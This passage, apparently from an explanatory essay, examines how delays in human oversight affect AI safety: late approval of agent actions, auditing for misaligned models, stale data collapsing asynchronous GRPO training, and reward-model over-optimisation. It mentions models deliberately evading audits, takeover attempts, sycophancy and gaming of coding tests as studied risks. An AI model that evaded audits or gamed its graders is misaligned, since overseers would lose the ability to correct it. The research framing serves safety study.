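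Tong then considers an operator who acts on the warning only from the next round on, so the first hazardous retrieval goes ahead and she can stop only later ones. The threshold for asking rises from 12% to 12%/γ, where γ is the weight of the next round relative to the current one. If γ is 0.9, the new threshold is about 13%.

The change in the threshold is small, but the loss in value is larger. If the same hazard comes up in every round and γ is 0.9, asking is worth 3,200 with an immediate response and 2,780 with a late one. The difference of 420 is the expected harm from the first retrieval. If there is only one round, a late response turns a gain of 320 into a loss of 100. Asking for a response that will come late is therefore worthwhile only if the hazard will come up again, and after an irreversible catastrophe there may be no later round.

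### The price of waiting for approval

A system can avoid acting before the judgement arrives by waiting for it, but it loses working time. Suppose the agent that takes 20 actions a minute stops completely for half an hour whenever it needs approval. If every action needs approval, the agent manages fewer than 48 actions a day instead of 28,800. If 1 action in 1,000 needs approval, it works for 50 minutes and then waits for 30, so it loses 37.5% of its time. At 1 in 10,000, it loses about 6%.

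Waiting for approval is worthwhile if the expected harm it prevents exceeds the cost of the delay. If half an hour of waiting costs €50 and an action could destroy data worth €10 million, waiting is worthwhile when the risk of that loss is above 1 in 200,000, provided that the reviewer would catch the mistake. An agent therefore needs at least a rough idea of which actions could do irreversible harm. Tong adds that questions are more informative when they are rare, so an operator has more reason to treat each one as a warning.

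Another option is to automate the approval. Buhl and colleagues suggest applying their debates to candidate actions before the agent takes them. This could greatly shorten the wait, but the automated judge's error rate would matter for every irreversible action. They expect this approach to solve only part of the high-stakes problem.

### Whether there will be a second round

The disagreement about advanced AI is largely over whether developers will get warnings they can act on. Anthropic's April 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* argues that developers can catch and fix misalignment (a system pursuing goals they did not intend) even without a full solution to the problem. They would audit a model during training with about half a dozen largely independent methods. If they found a warning sign, they would look for its cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. Monitoring after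 release would give them more chances to catch problems.

The proposal assumes that some known technique would probably expose a dangerous model before it did unrecoverable harm. Anthropic restricts this claim to early systems at roughly the level of human experts and expects it to weaken for systems that far exceed them. Repeated attempts also select for models that pass the audits, whether or not they are safe. Suppose each audit misses a misaligned model 30% of the time, the misses are independent and aligned models always pass. The chance that a model which passes is nevertheless misaligned depends on how often training goes wrong:

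| Share of training attempts that produce a misaligned model | Two audits | Six audits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8% | 0.07% |
| 99% | 90% | 7% |

More audits help a great deal, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason, as they could if a model deliberately evaded them.

*Irretrievability* takes the opposing view that a project can offer many chances to fix small errors and still only one chance overall. Its example is France's defence plan before the Second World War. French commanders expected a German army to need at least three days, and probably a week, to cross the Ardennes forest, which would give them time to move troops there. The Germans crossed quickly enough to defeat France. France could not rebuild its defences in time, even though the invasion was gradual and the country had learned from an earlier war.

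*On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* argues that although developers may have to get a decisive case right the first time, they can learn beforehand from failures that fall short of catastrophe, including a takeover attempt that they catch. The moon landing succeeded because engineers had learned enough from less dangerous work. Whether AI developers can do the same depends on how closely a model's behaviour in low-stakes tests resembles its behaviour when it could do irreversible harm. The essay also notes that if two AI systems seek power six months apart instead of a few days apart, people have more time to regain control after the first attempt.

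Both positions depend on the ratio of oversight latency to the time between the first detectable sign of a fault and irreversible harm. The bumpers proposal works only if this ratio stays below 1 for every fault that could cause a catastrophe. The opposing view holds if the ratio exceeds 1 even once, which could happen because the harm comes too fast, the signs are unreadable or the fault disables the means of correction. Developers can keep the ratio low before release by holding a model back until the audits are complete, as long as it cannot do serious harm during testing, but they no longer control how fast harm develops once the model is released.

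A ratio below 1 on average may still be too high. Suppose correction takes 3 hours and irreversible harm occurs on average 30 hours after the first sign, with a constant hourly risk until it occurs. The harm then occurs before the correction in about 10% of incidents, and the chance of at least one such failure in ten incidents is 63%. To keep that chance below 1%, the company would have to correct each fault within about two minutes.

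## Experiments: language models trained on stale data

Developers who train language models with reinforcement learning often accept late feedback because it saves time. In this kind of training, the model writes several answers to each problem, an automatic checker scores them, and an update makes the better answers more likely. Synchronous training waits for every answer in a batch before it updates the model. A few answers are far longer than the rest, so most of the hardware sits idle while they finish. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a batch whose longest answer had 30,720 tokens (word fragments), while the average was 3,536, and reports that 88.5% of the generation time went to waiting.

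Asynchronous training removes most of this wait. One copy of the model keeps writing answers while another trains on the finished ones. The writing copy receives new weights only from time to time, so the training copy learns from answers written by an older version of itself. In a comparison in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026), asynchronous training cut the time per training step from 97 seconds to 26. *BRACE* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calls it the standard way to scale up reinforcement learning for language models.

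These experiments isolate one part of oversight latency. The automatic checker compares each answer with a known solution, so its verdict is correct however old the answer is. Delay affects only the verdict's relevance, because the current model may no longer make the same mistake. The experiments don't cover slow or mistaken reviewers, or reward models that go out of date.

### When training collapses

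*Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* varied the staleness and the learning rate together. GRPO, a common training method, raises the probability of answers that score above the average for the same problem and lowers the probability of the rest. It has a built-in limit, called the clip, which stops it from pushing a token's probability further once that probability has moved more than 20% in the intended direction since an older copy of the model wrote the token. The study used no other correction for stale data.

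The researchers trained two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and 3B, on 7,500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. Each update used 2,048 answers. The writing copy received new weights every 8, 16 or 32 updates, so staleness rose by one with each update and dropped back to zero at each synchronisation. Both models gave the same results. The table shows the update at which reward suddenly dropped, with learning rates in units of 10⁻⁷:

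| Updates between synchronisations | Rate 10 | Rate 5 | Rate 2 | Rate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

In the middle row, multiplying the interval of 16 by the learning rate gives 160, 80, 32 and 16. The first three runs collapsed and the fourth was stable. Across the whole table, every run with a product of 16 or less (1.6 × 10⁻⁶ in ordinary units) was stable, and every run with a product of 32 or more collapsed. Doubling the interval therefore roughly halves the highest safe learning rate.

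Longer runs narrowed the gap. With an interval of 32, the 3B model stayed stable for about 1,400 updates at four learning rates between 0.5 and 0.8. At 0.8, the product of the interval and the learning rate is 25.6, so the limit for this model lies between 25.6 and 32.

The time to collapse, by contrast, was inversely proportional to the learning rate and did not depend on the interval. In the middle row, 32 updates at rate 10, 64 at rate 5 and 160 at rate 2 all multiply to 320 (3.2 × 10⁻⁵). For a larger model, Qwen3-8B, with an interval of 16, the product was 640. The exact match at 320 is partly due to rounding, because the researchers could date a collapse only to the next synchronisation. With an interval of 32, a collapse anywhere in the first 32 updates counts as update 32. Allowing for this, the Llama results fit any value between 288 and 320. Most combinations were run only once,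 but three repeats of the 3B model with an interval of 32 collapsed at the same synchronisations.

Because of these two rules, a lower learning rate can appear to fix training when it only delays the collapse. With an interval of 16, halving the rate from 2 to 1 made training stable. With an interval of 32, the same change moved the collapse from update 160 to update 320. Reward in the unstable runs could rise at first on the training problems and on separate test problems, so a developer who stopped watching after 200 updates might have concluded that the lower rate had worked.

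The researchers also looked for a warning sign in the gradients, which give the direction of each update before the optimiser adjusts it. They measured how similar the directions of consecutive gradients were, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. In stable runs, the similarity settled near 0. With an interval of 32 and a rate of 1, it also fell to about 0.05, and it rose only shortly before the collapse. Low similarity is therefore weak evidence of stability near the limit, where a warning would be most useful.

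### Why the safe learning rate shrinks with the interval

In the study's explanation, the distance the model moves between synchronisations is at most proportional to the number of updates times the learning rate. The further the model has moved, the more the stale data can bias the next update. This bias is dangerous if it pushes the model further in the direction it has already moved.

GRPO's scoring can have this effect. It divides by the spread of the scores, which gives more weight to problems on which the answers are mostly right or mostly wrong. Suppose the older copy solved a problem 10% of the time and the current one solves it 20% of the time. In a simplified version with very large groups, the stale data give the problem a weight of 1/√(0.1 × 0.9), or 3.3, instead of 1/√(0.2 × 0.8), or 2.5, so the push towards further improvement is a third too strong. On problems that the model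 usually solves, the stale weight is too small, which slows improvement. The net effect depends on the mix of problems and on other parts of the method.

If the reinforcing effect is stronger, the language model keeps drifting in the same direction from one synchronisation to the next. The optimiser, AdamW, rescales updates so that their size depends mostly on the learning rate. In the study's theoretical model, a strong drift therefore covers a roughly fixed distance per unit of learning rate, and training collapses once the language model has moved too far for the old data to guide it. This would explain why doubling the learning rate halves the time to collapse. The researchers did not measure the bias or the drift directly, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

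The limit on the product of interval and learning rate has the same form as the control-theory limit on the product of delay and gain, but the mechanism appears to be different. Late corrections in the control loop make the error oscillate around a fixed target, whereas in the proposed account of GRPO, the stale data themselves push the model onward, without necessarily causing oscillation.

The timing of the collapses also fits the control model poorly. In the earlier example of an assistant that refuses too much, swings grow about four times as fast when the delay is twice the limit as when it is 10% over. But the three Llama runs at rate 5 all collapsed at update 64, even though their products were 40, 80 and 160.

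### A case where the interval did affect the timing

Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *GAC*, found that training collapsed sooner when the data was staler. They trained Qwen3-1.7B at a learning rate of 10 in the same units, using text generated by a copy of the model that lagged 8, 16 or 32 updates behind. Plain GRPO collapsed at about update 220, 150 and 130 respectively, while synchronous training remained stable.

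All three runs are well past the Llama limit, with products of 80, 160 and 320, so their failure agrees with the first rule. The timing of the collapses does not agree with the second rule, possibly because the drift had not reached full speed at the shorter lags. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* allows for this, since in its theory a longer lag speeds up the drift until the speed levels off. The collapse times fit that pattern loosely, because the first doubling of the lag brought the collapse forward by about 70 updates and the second by only 20.

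The warning also came earlier. At a lag of 8, consecutive gradients began to align around update 180, about 40 updates before the collapse. At a lag of 16, they began to align around update 80, which left about 70 updates to react. These runs were far over the Llama limit, whereas the runs with late warnings were close to it.

Xu and colleagues used this warning sign to correct updates. If the alignment is at most 0.05, their method applies the update as usual. Between 0.05 and 0.3, it shrinks only the part of the update that repeats the previous direction. At 0.3 or above, it skips the update. The method remained stable at a lag of 32, where plain training collapsed. At a lag of 16, Qwen3-8B trained with this method averaged 53.7% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 48.0% for plain asynchronous training and 53.8% for synchronous training.

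### When old answers only look worse

Stale data can also appear harmful when they are not. In the training logs of Hu and colleagues at the Chinese company Meituan, answers from the current version of the model passed the checker 58.9% of the time, and answers from one version earlier passed 55.6%. But harder problems tend to need longer answers, which are more likely to be unfinished when the model is updated. The older answers had a median length of 1,495 tokens, compared with 1,015 for the newer ones. When the researchers compared problems of similar difficulty, the gap of 3.3 points shrank to at most 0.6.

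This check is partly circular, because the researchers defined difficulty by the pass rate. If staleness lowered the pass rate on a problem from 55% to 45%, the problem would move into a harder group, and the comparison within each group might still show no difference. The speed of learning provides a stronger argument. The pass rate was rising by 0.113 points per training step, so a copy three versions old should do only about 0.3 points worse than the current one.

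Hu and colleagues compared rewards over 100 training steps to see how training on answers from older versions of the model affects learning. Their system allowed answers up to three versions old, and its rewards stayed close to those of synchronous training. A rival method that used answers one version old ended with lower reward, so the age limit alone did not determine the result.

Consecutive versions were 16 updates apart, so the oldest answers could be about 48 updates old, although the average answer was about one version old. The synchronous baseline's data were not completely fresh either, because it also made 16 updates on each batch. Hu and colleagues do not report the learning rate, so we cannot calculate how close their system was to a collapse limit. Their result shows that this amount of staleness can be harmless, but it does not contradict the collapse experiments.

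### Time spent writing and time spent waiting

Li and colleagues at ByteDance divide staleness into two parts. Generation staleness builds up while the model is still writing an answer, and waiting staleness builds up while the finished answer sits in a queue. If an answer starts under version 100, finishes when the trainer has reached version 103 and enters training at version 108, it has three updates of generation staleness and five of waiting staleness. (If the writing copy switches to newer weights partway through, the first part is an average over the tokens.)

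The researchers first varied how old an answer could be and still be used in training. Early in training, Qwen3-8B learned more slowly with higher limits, and most slowly with the highest they tried, 8 updates. With no limit, the copies of the model that wrote answers produced them faster than the trainer could use them. The resulting backlog added to the delay without making training faster.

Their remedy is to discard surplus answers whenever the queue exceeds a target length. This keeps the delay constant, as it did for the earlier reviewers who judged every second record. Filtering by total age would mostly remove long answers, which Hu and colleagues found are often the most informative. Problems that the model solved about half the time gave the strongest training signal, and their answers were longer and older than those to very easy problems.

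Li and colleagues therefore count waiting time in full but discount generation time if the updated model still gives similar probabilities to the text written so far. They compared average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, using the best checkpoint from the first 300 training steps:

| Training method | Qwen3-8B, text only | Qwen3-4B, with code tools |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.1% | 45.1% |
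| Asynchronous, no filter | 36.3% | 29.2% |
| Filter on total age | 39.2% | 45.8% |
| Filter with discounted generation time | 41.3% | 47.9% |

A training step with the last method took 28 seconds, only two more than without a filter. When the researchers ignored waiting time in the ranking, Qwen3-8B scored 36.2%, no better than without a filter. Much of the harm from staleness in this system was therefore avoidable, because it came from an unnecessary queue.

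### How corrections extend the limit

Other methods keep the old data but change how much it counts. *Probe the Harness* (Pan, 2026) tested truncated importance sampling, which multiplies each token's update by the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the older copy that wrote it, capped at 2. If the older copy had a 20% chance of choosing a token and the current model has a 1% chance, the token gets a twentieth of its normal weight.

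Pan trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, with 96 updates between synchronisations and a learning rate of 20 in the same units. Without the correction, accuracy peaked at 73–74% and then fell below 30% in all three runs, whereas with it accuracy ended at 76–79%. When Pan shortened the interval to 64 updates, the uncorrected runs also completed all 100 updates without a collapse in accuracy.

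The uncorrected runs were supposed to use GRPO's clip, but it had no effect because the training software compared the current model with itself instead of with the older copy. The ratio was therefore always 1 and never reached the clip's limits. The only sign of this in the logs was that no tokens had been clipped. The Llama experiments used the same software, verl, and also made one update per batch, so their clip may have been inactive too. If so, the limits measured in those experiments apply to training with less protection than the researchers intended.

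Even a working clip has drawbacks when data is very stale. In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) trained a model for 1,024 updates on each set of answers. With the usual clip, so many tokens had moved past the limit that learning levelled off early. With a much looser clip, the model learned well at first but then collapsed.

The researchers traced the collapse to poor answers that the current model would almost never start writing. GRPO kept lowering the probability of the later tokens in those answers, although the model was very unlikely to reach them. Removing only the tokens that had become extremely improbable did not help, but removing the tokens after them did. The final method drops an entire below-average answer if any of its tokens has fallen below one ten-thousandth of its original probability. On four of five models, this matched or beat standard GRPO after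 4,096 updates, while generating answers in four rounds instead of 1,024.

Corrections don't always prevent delay from lowering accuracy. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports accuracy between 46.3% and 46.6% as the interval grows from 8 to 128 updates. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), however, average accuracy fell for every algorithm, with or without the paper's correction, as the number of updates per set of answers rose from 4 to 16.

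### Why the numbers do not carry over

The results without special corrections show how much the limit varies between experiments:

| Experiment | Interval or lag (updates) | Learning rate (10⁻⁷) | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama models | 16 | 1 | 16 | Stable |
| Llama models | 32 | 1 | 32 | Collapse at update 320 |
| Li and colleagues | Up to 8 | 10 | Up to 80 | Slower early learning |
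| Xu and colleagues | 8 | 10 | 80 | Collapse near update 220 |
| Pan | 64 | 20 | 1,280 | No collapse in 100 updates |
| Pan | 96 | 20 | 1,920 | Collapse after update 80 |

The products of learning rate and delay are only roughly comparable, because an interval of 16 updates means an average lag of about 8. Even so, Pan's model trained for 100 updates without collapsing at a product 40 times the one at which the Llama models collapsed. The experiments differed in model, problems, batch size and length, and nobody has separated these effects. A developer can use the product rule to adjust the learning rate when the delay changes within one system, but has to measure the limit for each new system.

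Even the number of updates is an imperfect measure of staleness. In *Stale but Stable*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model at lags of 1 and 8. Its benchmark score stayed near 0.30 at a lag of 1, but at a lag of 8 it rose to about 0.34 and then fell to 0.14 by step 449. They point out that the software that writes answers and the software that trains the model can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. Two systems with the same lag can therefore differ in how far the current model has moved from the one that produced the data.

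### If people had to supply the verdicts

Within one system, the product rule limits how far a model can safely move between sets of fresh answers. Splitting that movement into more, smaller updates does not raise the limit. If each set takes longer to arrive, training has to slow down in proportion.

The stable Llama runs of about 1,400 updates used about 44 sets of answers, one for every 32 updates. An automatic checker scored them almost at once. If training had instead waited for people to review each set, the reviews would have added less than two days at an hour per set, or about ten months at a week per set. Tian and colleagues' method needed only four sets for its 4,096 updates, so week-long reviews would have added a month, although each set was much larger. Even a Llama set contained 65,536 answers, far more than a review team could mark in a week, so developers who want human judgement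 at this scale usually rely on reward models.

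## Experiments: automated judges that people correct only now and then

A reward model is an automated judge that scores each answer as soon as the model being trained has written it, so training never has to wait for a person. People correct the judge at intervals by labelling some recent answers and retraining it on them. The delay in human feedback is the time between the judge's mistake and its correction, and during that time every update teaches the model that mistake.

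*Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) treats an AI system as a set of nested feedback loops. The loop that corrects the model while it runs is fast, and the one that updates its weights is the slowest. A correction to the judge reaches the model only through weight updates.

The time between scheduled checks understates the delay, because people also have to notice the mistake. Suppose an assistant gives 100,000 answers a day, and 1 in 1,000 is bad in a way that its judge wrongly approves. If people check 500 random answers a week, they will take two weeks on average to find the first example. By then the assistant has given about 1,400 such answers, and nobody has started to retrain the judge. During training, every update also makes the approved fault more common.

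### The point where more training makes a model worse

Over-optimisation occurs when a model's score from the judge keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls. Measuring this takes far more human verdicts than researchers can afford, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained much smaller reward models on 90,000 of those labels. They then trained a language model against the small reward models and treated the large model's score as the true reward.

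The researchers tracked how far the language model had moved from its starting point by its KL divergence. This is the average logarithm of how much more likely the new model is than the old one to write the answers it now gives. It behaves like a squared distance, so they used its square root, d. After reinforcement learning, the gain in true reward closely followed

R(d) = d(α − β ln d),

where α and β depend on the judge. A larger α means more improvement per unit of distance, and a larger β means that the improvement fades sooner. From this formula we can work out a deadline for refreshing the judge:

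1. The slope of the curve is α − β ln d − β. While it is positive, moving further improves the model.
2. The slope reaches zero at d = exp(α/β − 1). Beyond this turning point, further training against the same judge makes the model worse.
3. In runs without a penalty on movement, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates, so d grew roughly in proportion to that number. If the model moves a distance v per update, it reaches the turning point after exp(α/β − 1)/v updates.

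Take α = 0.6, β = 0.2 and v = 0.01, values chosen only for illustration. The turning point is at d = 7.4, which the model reaches after 739 updates. At one update a minute, the deadline is about 12 hours. Whatever the values of α and β, the curve has the same shape once we measure distance in multiples of the turning point:

| Distance, as a multiple of the turning point | Time in the example | True gain, as a share of the peak |
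|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3 hours | 60% |
| 0.5 | 6 hours | 85% |
| 1 | 12 hours | 100% |
| 1.5 | 18 hours | 89% |
| 2 | 25 hours | 61% |
| 2.7 | 33 hours | 0% |
| 4 | 49 hours | −155% |

Stopping early loses little, since a model that has gone half the distance already has 85% of the possible gain. A delay of a few hours past the deadline also loses little. But at about 2.7 times the deadline, the model is no better than before training, and after that it gets worse quickly.

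The judge's own scores keep rising after the turning point, so developers cannot use them to detect it. Developers can estimate α and β only by comparing those scores with true verdicts at several distances, which again requires people.

A better judge greatly extends the deadline, because α/β appears in an exponent. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models had a smaller β, while α barely changed. If β fell from 0.2 to 0.1 in the example, the deadline would grow from 12 hours to 10 days. If β were really 0.22 rather than the 0.2 the developers had estimated, they would have only about nine hours.

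People also need time to label the new answers. Suppose a refreshed judge stays reliable over the same distance, measured from the answers that people labelled for it. If developers collect answers every I hours, and labelling and retraining take L hours, a judge is I + L hours out of date just before its replacement arrives, and this sum has to stay within the deadline. With a 12-hour deadline and six hours of labelling and retraining, they have to collect new answers at least every six hours. If labelling and retraining take more than 12 hours, no schedule is fast enough, and the developers have to pause or slow training.

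Some training methods skip the separate judge and adjust the model directly on pairs of answers that people have ranked. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve fits these methods too, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the true reward. A parabola in d fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula. The turning point also depends on the method. Gao and colleagues found that when a developer has the model write n answers and keeps the one the judge scores highest, the true reward follows d(α − βd), which peaks at d = α/(2β).

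### More labels or more rounds

Gao and colleagues also calculated what repeated refreshes should achieve. If people refresh the judge so that training consists of k rounds of equal distance, and every new judge is as good near its own data as the first was, the final gain is

d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

The refreshes therefore add β × d × ln k. With the earlier values and a total distance of 20, a single round leaves the model almost exactly where it started. Two rounds give a gain of 2.8, four give 5.6 and eight give 8.3. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so the first few refreshes add the most. The formula must break down for very short rounds, because otherwise labelling more and more often would give unlimited gains.

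Refreshing the judge helps with its errors on unfamiliar answers but not with the random error in its scores. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to unfamiliar answers. If longer answers were better in the judge's training data, for example, the judge may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Labels on the model's current answers can correct this. Random error lowers α, because a model that selects for high scores partly selects for scores that are high by chance. The formula assumes that refreshing leaves α unchanged.

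Could developers avoid the refreshes by collecting many more labels at the start? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found that this buys surprisingly little. In their model, the true quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and people compare M pairs of answers. The average gain over the starting model is then at most

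σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where K is the KL divergence that the developers allow and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of N draws from a bell curve lies only about σ√(2 ln N) above the average. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the model further cannot raise this limit, though it can still lead to over-optimisation.

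If p is 10%, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the largest possible gain by only about half. The distance the model can usefully move grows by the same proportion, and so does the refresh deadline if the model moves at a steady speed. Aouad and colleagues tested the law on up to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, and the law fitted the results closely. Their proof assumes that developers choose the pairs without knowing anything about the answers' quality, so it does not limit what people can achieve by labelling answers from a model that has already improved.

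A refresh can also be too small to help. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of labels made a difference, but training four times on the same labels did not. At five minutes per comparison, ten people would need about two working days to make 2,000 comparisons, so training in the example with the 12-hour deadline would have to pause until they finished.

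### When a corrected judge comes too late for the model

The formula for repeated rounds assumes that a model can carry on from wherever the last round left it. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this with a language model of 410 million parameters. In each of four rounds:

1. The current model wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions.
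2. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, standing in for people, marked the better answer in each pair.
3. A new judge with 70 million parameters learned from the marks.
4. The language model trained against the new judge for 6,000 steps.

The researchers ran nearly every version of the experiment with eight random seeds. In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the KL divergence exceeded about 200. By the fourth round, models that restarted from the original version each time kept a positive score even at high divergence. The gap between the judge's score and the true score narrowed with each round, although most methods improved little after the third. Some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

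Training each new judge on the labels from all rounds so far worked best. Using only the latest labels, or a sample of constant size from all rounds, still helped but led to lower true scores. Old labels were therefore worth keeping even though they described answers from earlier models, perhaps because a restarted model produces similar answers again as it trains.

The starting model mattered even more. Runs that continued from the previous round's model, instead of going back to the original, over-optimised again in the second round. Their average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though each round used a new judge trained partly on labels for the model's latest answers. Runs that used the same labelling method but restarted from the original model improved in every round, so the labels were good enough to learn from.

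Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the model's answers. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model still sometimes does. Suppose earlier training has cut the chance of a plain, honest answer from 1 in 10 to 1 in a million. A batch of 256 answers used to contain about 26 honest ones, but now only about one batch in 3,900 contains any. Even a new judge that rates honesty correctly would then have almost no honest answers to reward.

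A late correction can therefore repair the judge without repairing the model. The damage is then irreversible within training unless developers go back to an earlier copy of the model, which means losing any useful training that came after it. Wolf and colleagues also tried a compromise, starting each round from a blend of the previous round's starting and final weights. This improved the average score from round to round, but the runs that had over-optimised most did not recover.

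Each round lasted 6,000 steps regardless of the true score, so shorter rounds might have prevented the damage. Wolf and colleagues stress that stopping early is important if a model will continue from its last version. Their models were also very small, and the blended runs did much better with a judge of 160 million parameters instead of 70 million.

The labels were simulated, so the experiment left out the time people would need to produce them. The four rounds took about 35 hours in total on one chip. If people had needed a week to label each round while training paused, the experiment would have lasted about a month. If training had instead continued at the same pace during one of those weeks, the model would have trained for about 115,000 steps against an outdated judge, 19 times as many as in a normal round.

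Running more rounds does not guarantee that the judge and the model will stop changing, either. Wolf and colleagues call a judge stable if training a model against it, then retraining the judge on that model's answers, would produce the same judge. An existing theorem guarantees steady progress towards a stable judge, but it requires, among other conditions, that a small change in the judge cause only a small change in the model's answers. Reinforcement learning generally violates this condition, because a slight change in scores can make a quite different answer the best one. In control terms, the gain may be too high for the loop to settle.

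### Judges that learn along with the model

If the judge updated itself continuously, people would not have to keep up with training. In *The Flip Side of RLHF*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a judge that updates itself at every training step without new human labels. It predicts the average score for each prompt, then treats the model's answers that score clearly above that average as positive examples and those clearly below it as negative ones. The judge then learns to separate the two groups more sharply.

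The judge's average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%, and a language model trained with the improved judge won 33.9% of comparisons on the Arena-Hard benchmark, up from 30.2%. The method removes the delay, but the judge generates its own labels. If it overrates flattery, flattering answers will tend to score above average and become positive examples, so the updates may well strengthen that error. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of how models exploit flawed judges, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn that a judge and a model that adapt to each other often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them.

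In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested how often an automated judge should learn. They trained a language model, the attacker, to find answers that a fixed reward model wrongly scores highly. At the same time, they trained a detector to recognise such answers from the reward model's internal activity. For the first 200 steps, the detector learned once after every five attacker updates. After that, it learned only when its ratings of the attacker's recent answers were, on average, more likely genuine than not, which suggested that the attacker was evading it.

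The researchers then froze the detector and used it to reduce the reward for suspicious answers while they trained another model. They repeated the experiment with different update schedules:

| Attacker updates per detector update | Sycophantic answers | Coding tasks gamed | Average length in a summarising task (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40.6% | 24.1% | 174 |
| 5 | 36.4% | 18.4% | 157 |
| 7 | 36.1% | 19.2% | 160 |
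| 10 | 38.2% | 22.2% | 167 |

Lower numbers are better in every column, so schedules of five or seven worked best. Beigi and colleagues explain that a detector that learns too slowly misses new tricks, while one that learns too fast leaves the attacker with no useful signal, so the attacker stops finding tricks for the detector to learn from. The second problem arises only when a detector needs an opponent to practise on, so it is not a reason for people to delay correcting a judge they know to be wrong.

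The later schedule, which trains the detector when it seems to be failing, would suit human oversight because people could concentrate on the moments when the judge needs correction. But it is hard to copy. All the answers in this stage came from an attacker, so high confidence that they were genuine suggested that the detector was failing. In ordinary training, the same confidence might only mean that the model was answering well.

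With the reward model alone, 67.6% of answers were sycophantic and the model gamed 56.9% of coding tasks. The frozen detector cut these figures to 36.4% and 18.4%, while retraining the reward model on the attacker's answers cut them only to 43.1% and 32.3%. Beigi and colleagues call such retraining a "one-time fix" that a model can eventually get around, whereas the detector checks every answer. But the detector did not learn during this stage either, so the comparison shows that it worked better than retraining, not how long that advantage would have lasted.

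The training curves also suggest that a single refresh deadline would not suit every fault. In the length task, true performance followed the familiar pattern of an early peak and a slow decline. In the sycophancy task, it tracked the judge's score for a long time before diverging from it. The divergence came earliest in the coding task, where true performance collapsed to below its level before training once the model learned to game the tests. A deadline estimated from the sycophancy curve would have been far too late for the coding fault.

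A fixed judge can become less accurate as the model it judges changes. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that the readings of a fixed probe, a small detector attached to a model's internal activity, shift as the model trains, and that the probe's accuracy before training poorly predicts its accuracy during training. People who check a judge therefore need to test it on the current model.

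Models that score better with automated judges than with their users may already be in wide use. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not match what the user intended. This is one reviewer's impression, and it doesn't establish how the model came to behave that way.

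### Fast verdicts where the truth is hard to see

In all these experiments, researchers could measure how wrong the judge was, because they had a larger reward model or a set of tests to compare it with. For many decisions, nobody has such a reference. The value of a research proposal, for example, may become clear only after years of work.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared AI judges with experienced AI safety researchers on this kind of question. An AI model wrote research proposals, and groups of four researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and on which the researchers felt strongly confident. For each pair, a judge has to pick the proposal the researchers preferred.

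The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree on 77%. Guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so even the best score is barely distinguishable from chance. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions.

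Baig and colleagues report that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance as judges, although both were among the leading models on general benchmarks for AI agents. A developer therefore cannot assume that the most capable model is the best judge.

The human figure is also less reliable than it looks. The researchers' agreement is used in place of a correct answer, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. Estimated agreement was 53% before discussion. After discussion, and counting only strongly confident verdicts, it was 68%, and it reached 77% only for pairs with a clear difference in score. Part of the improvement came from leaving out the hard cases, which someone overseeing a real system would still have to decide.

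Some of the disagreements had simple causes, such as a researcher misreading a proposal the first time. A commenter on the *TASTE* forum post estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and noted that Fable 5 wrote very little before answering and could not search the web. The test therefore compares two fairly quick judgements, and both the researchers and Fable 5 might do better with more time.

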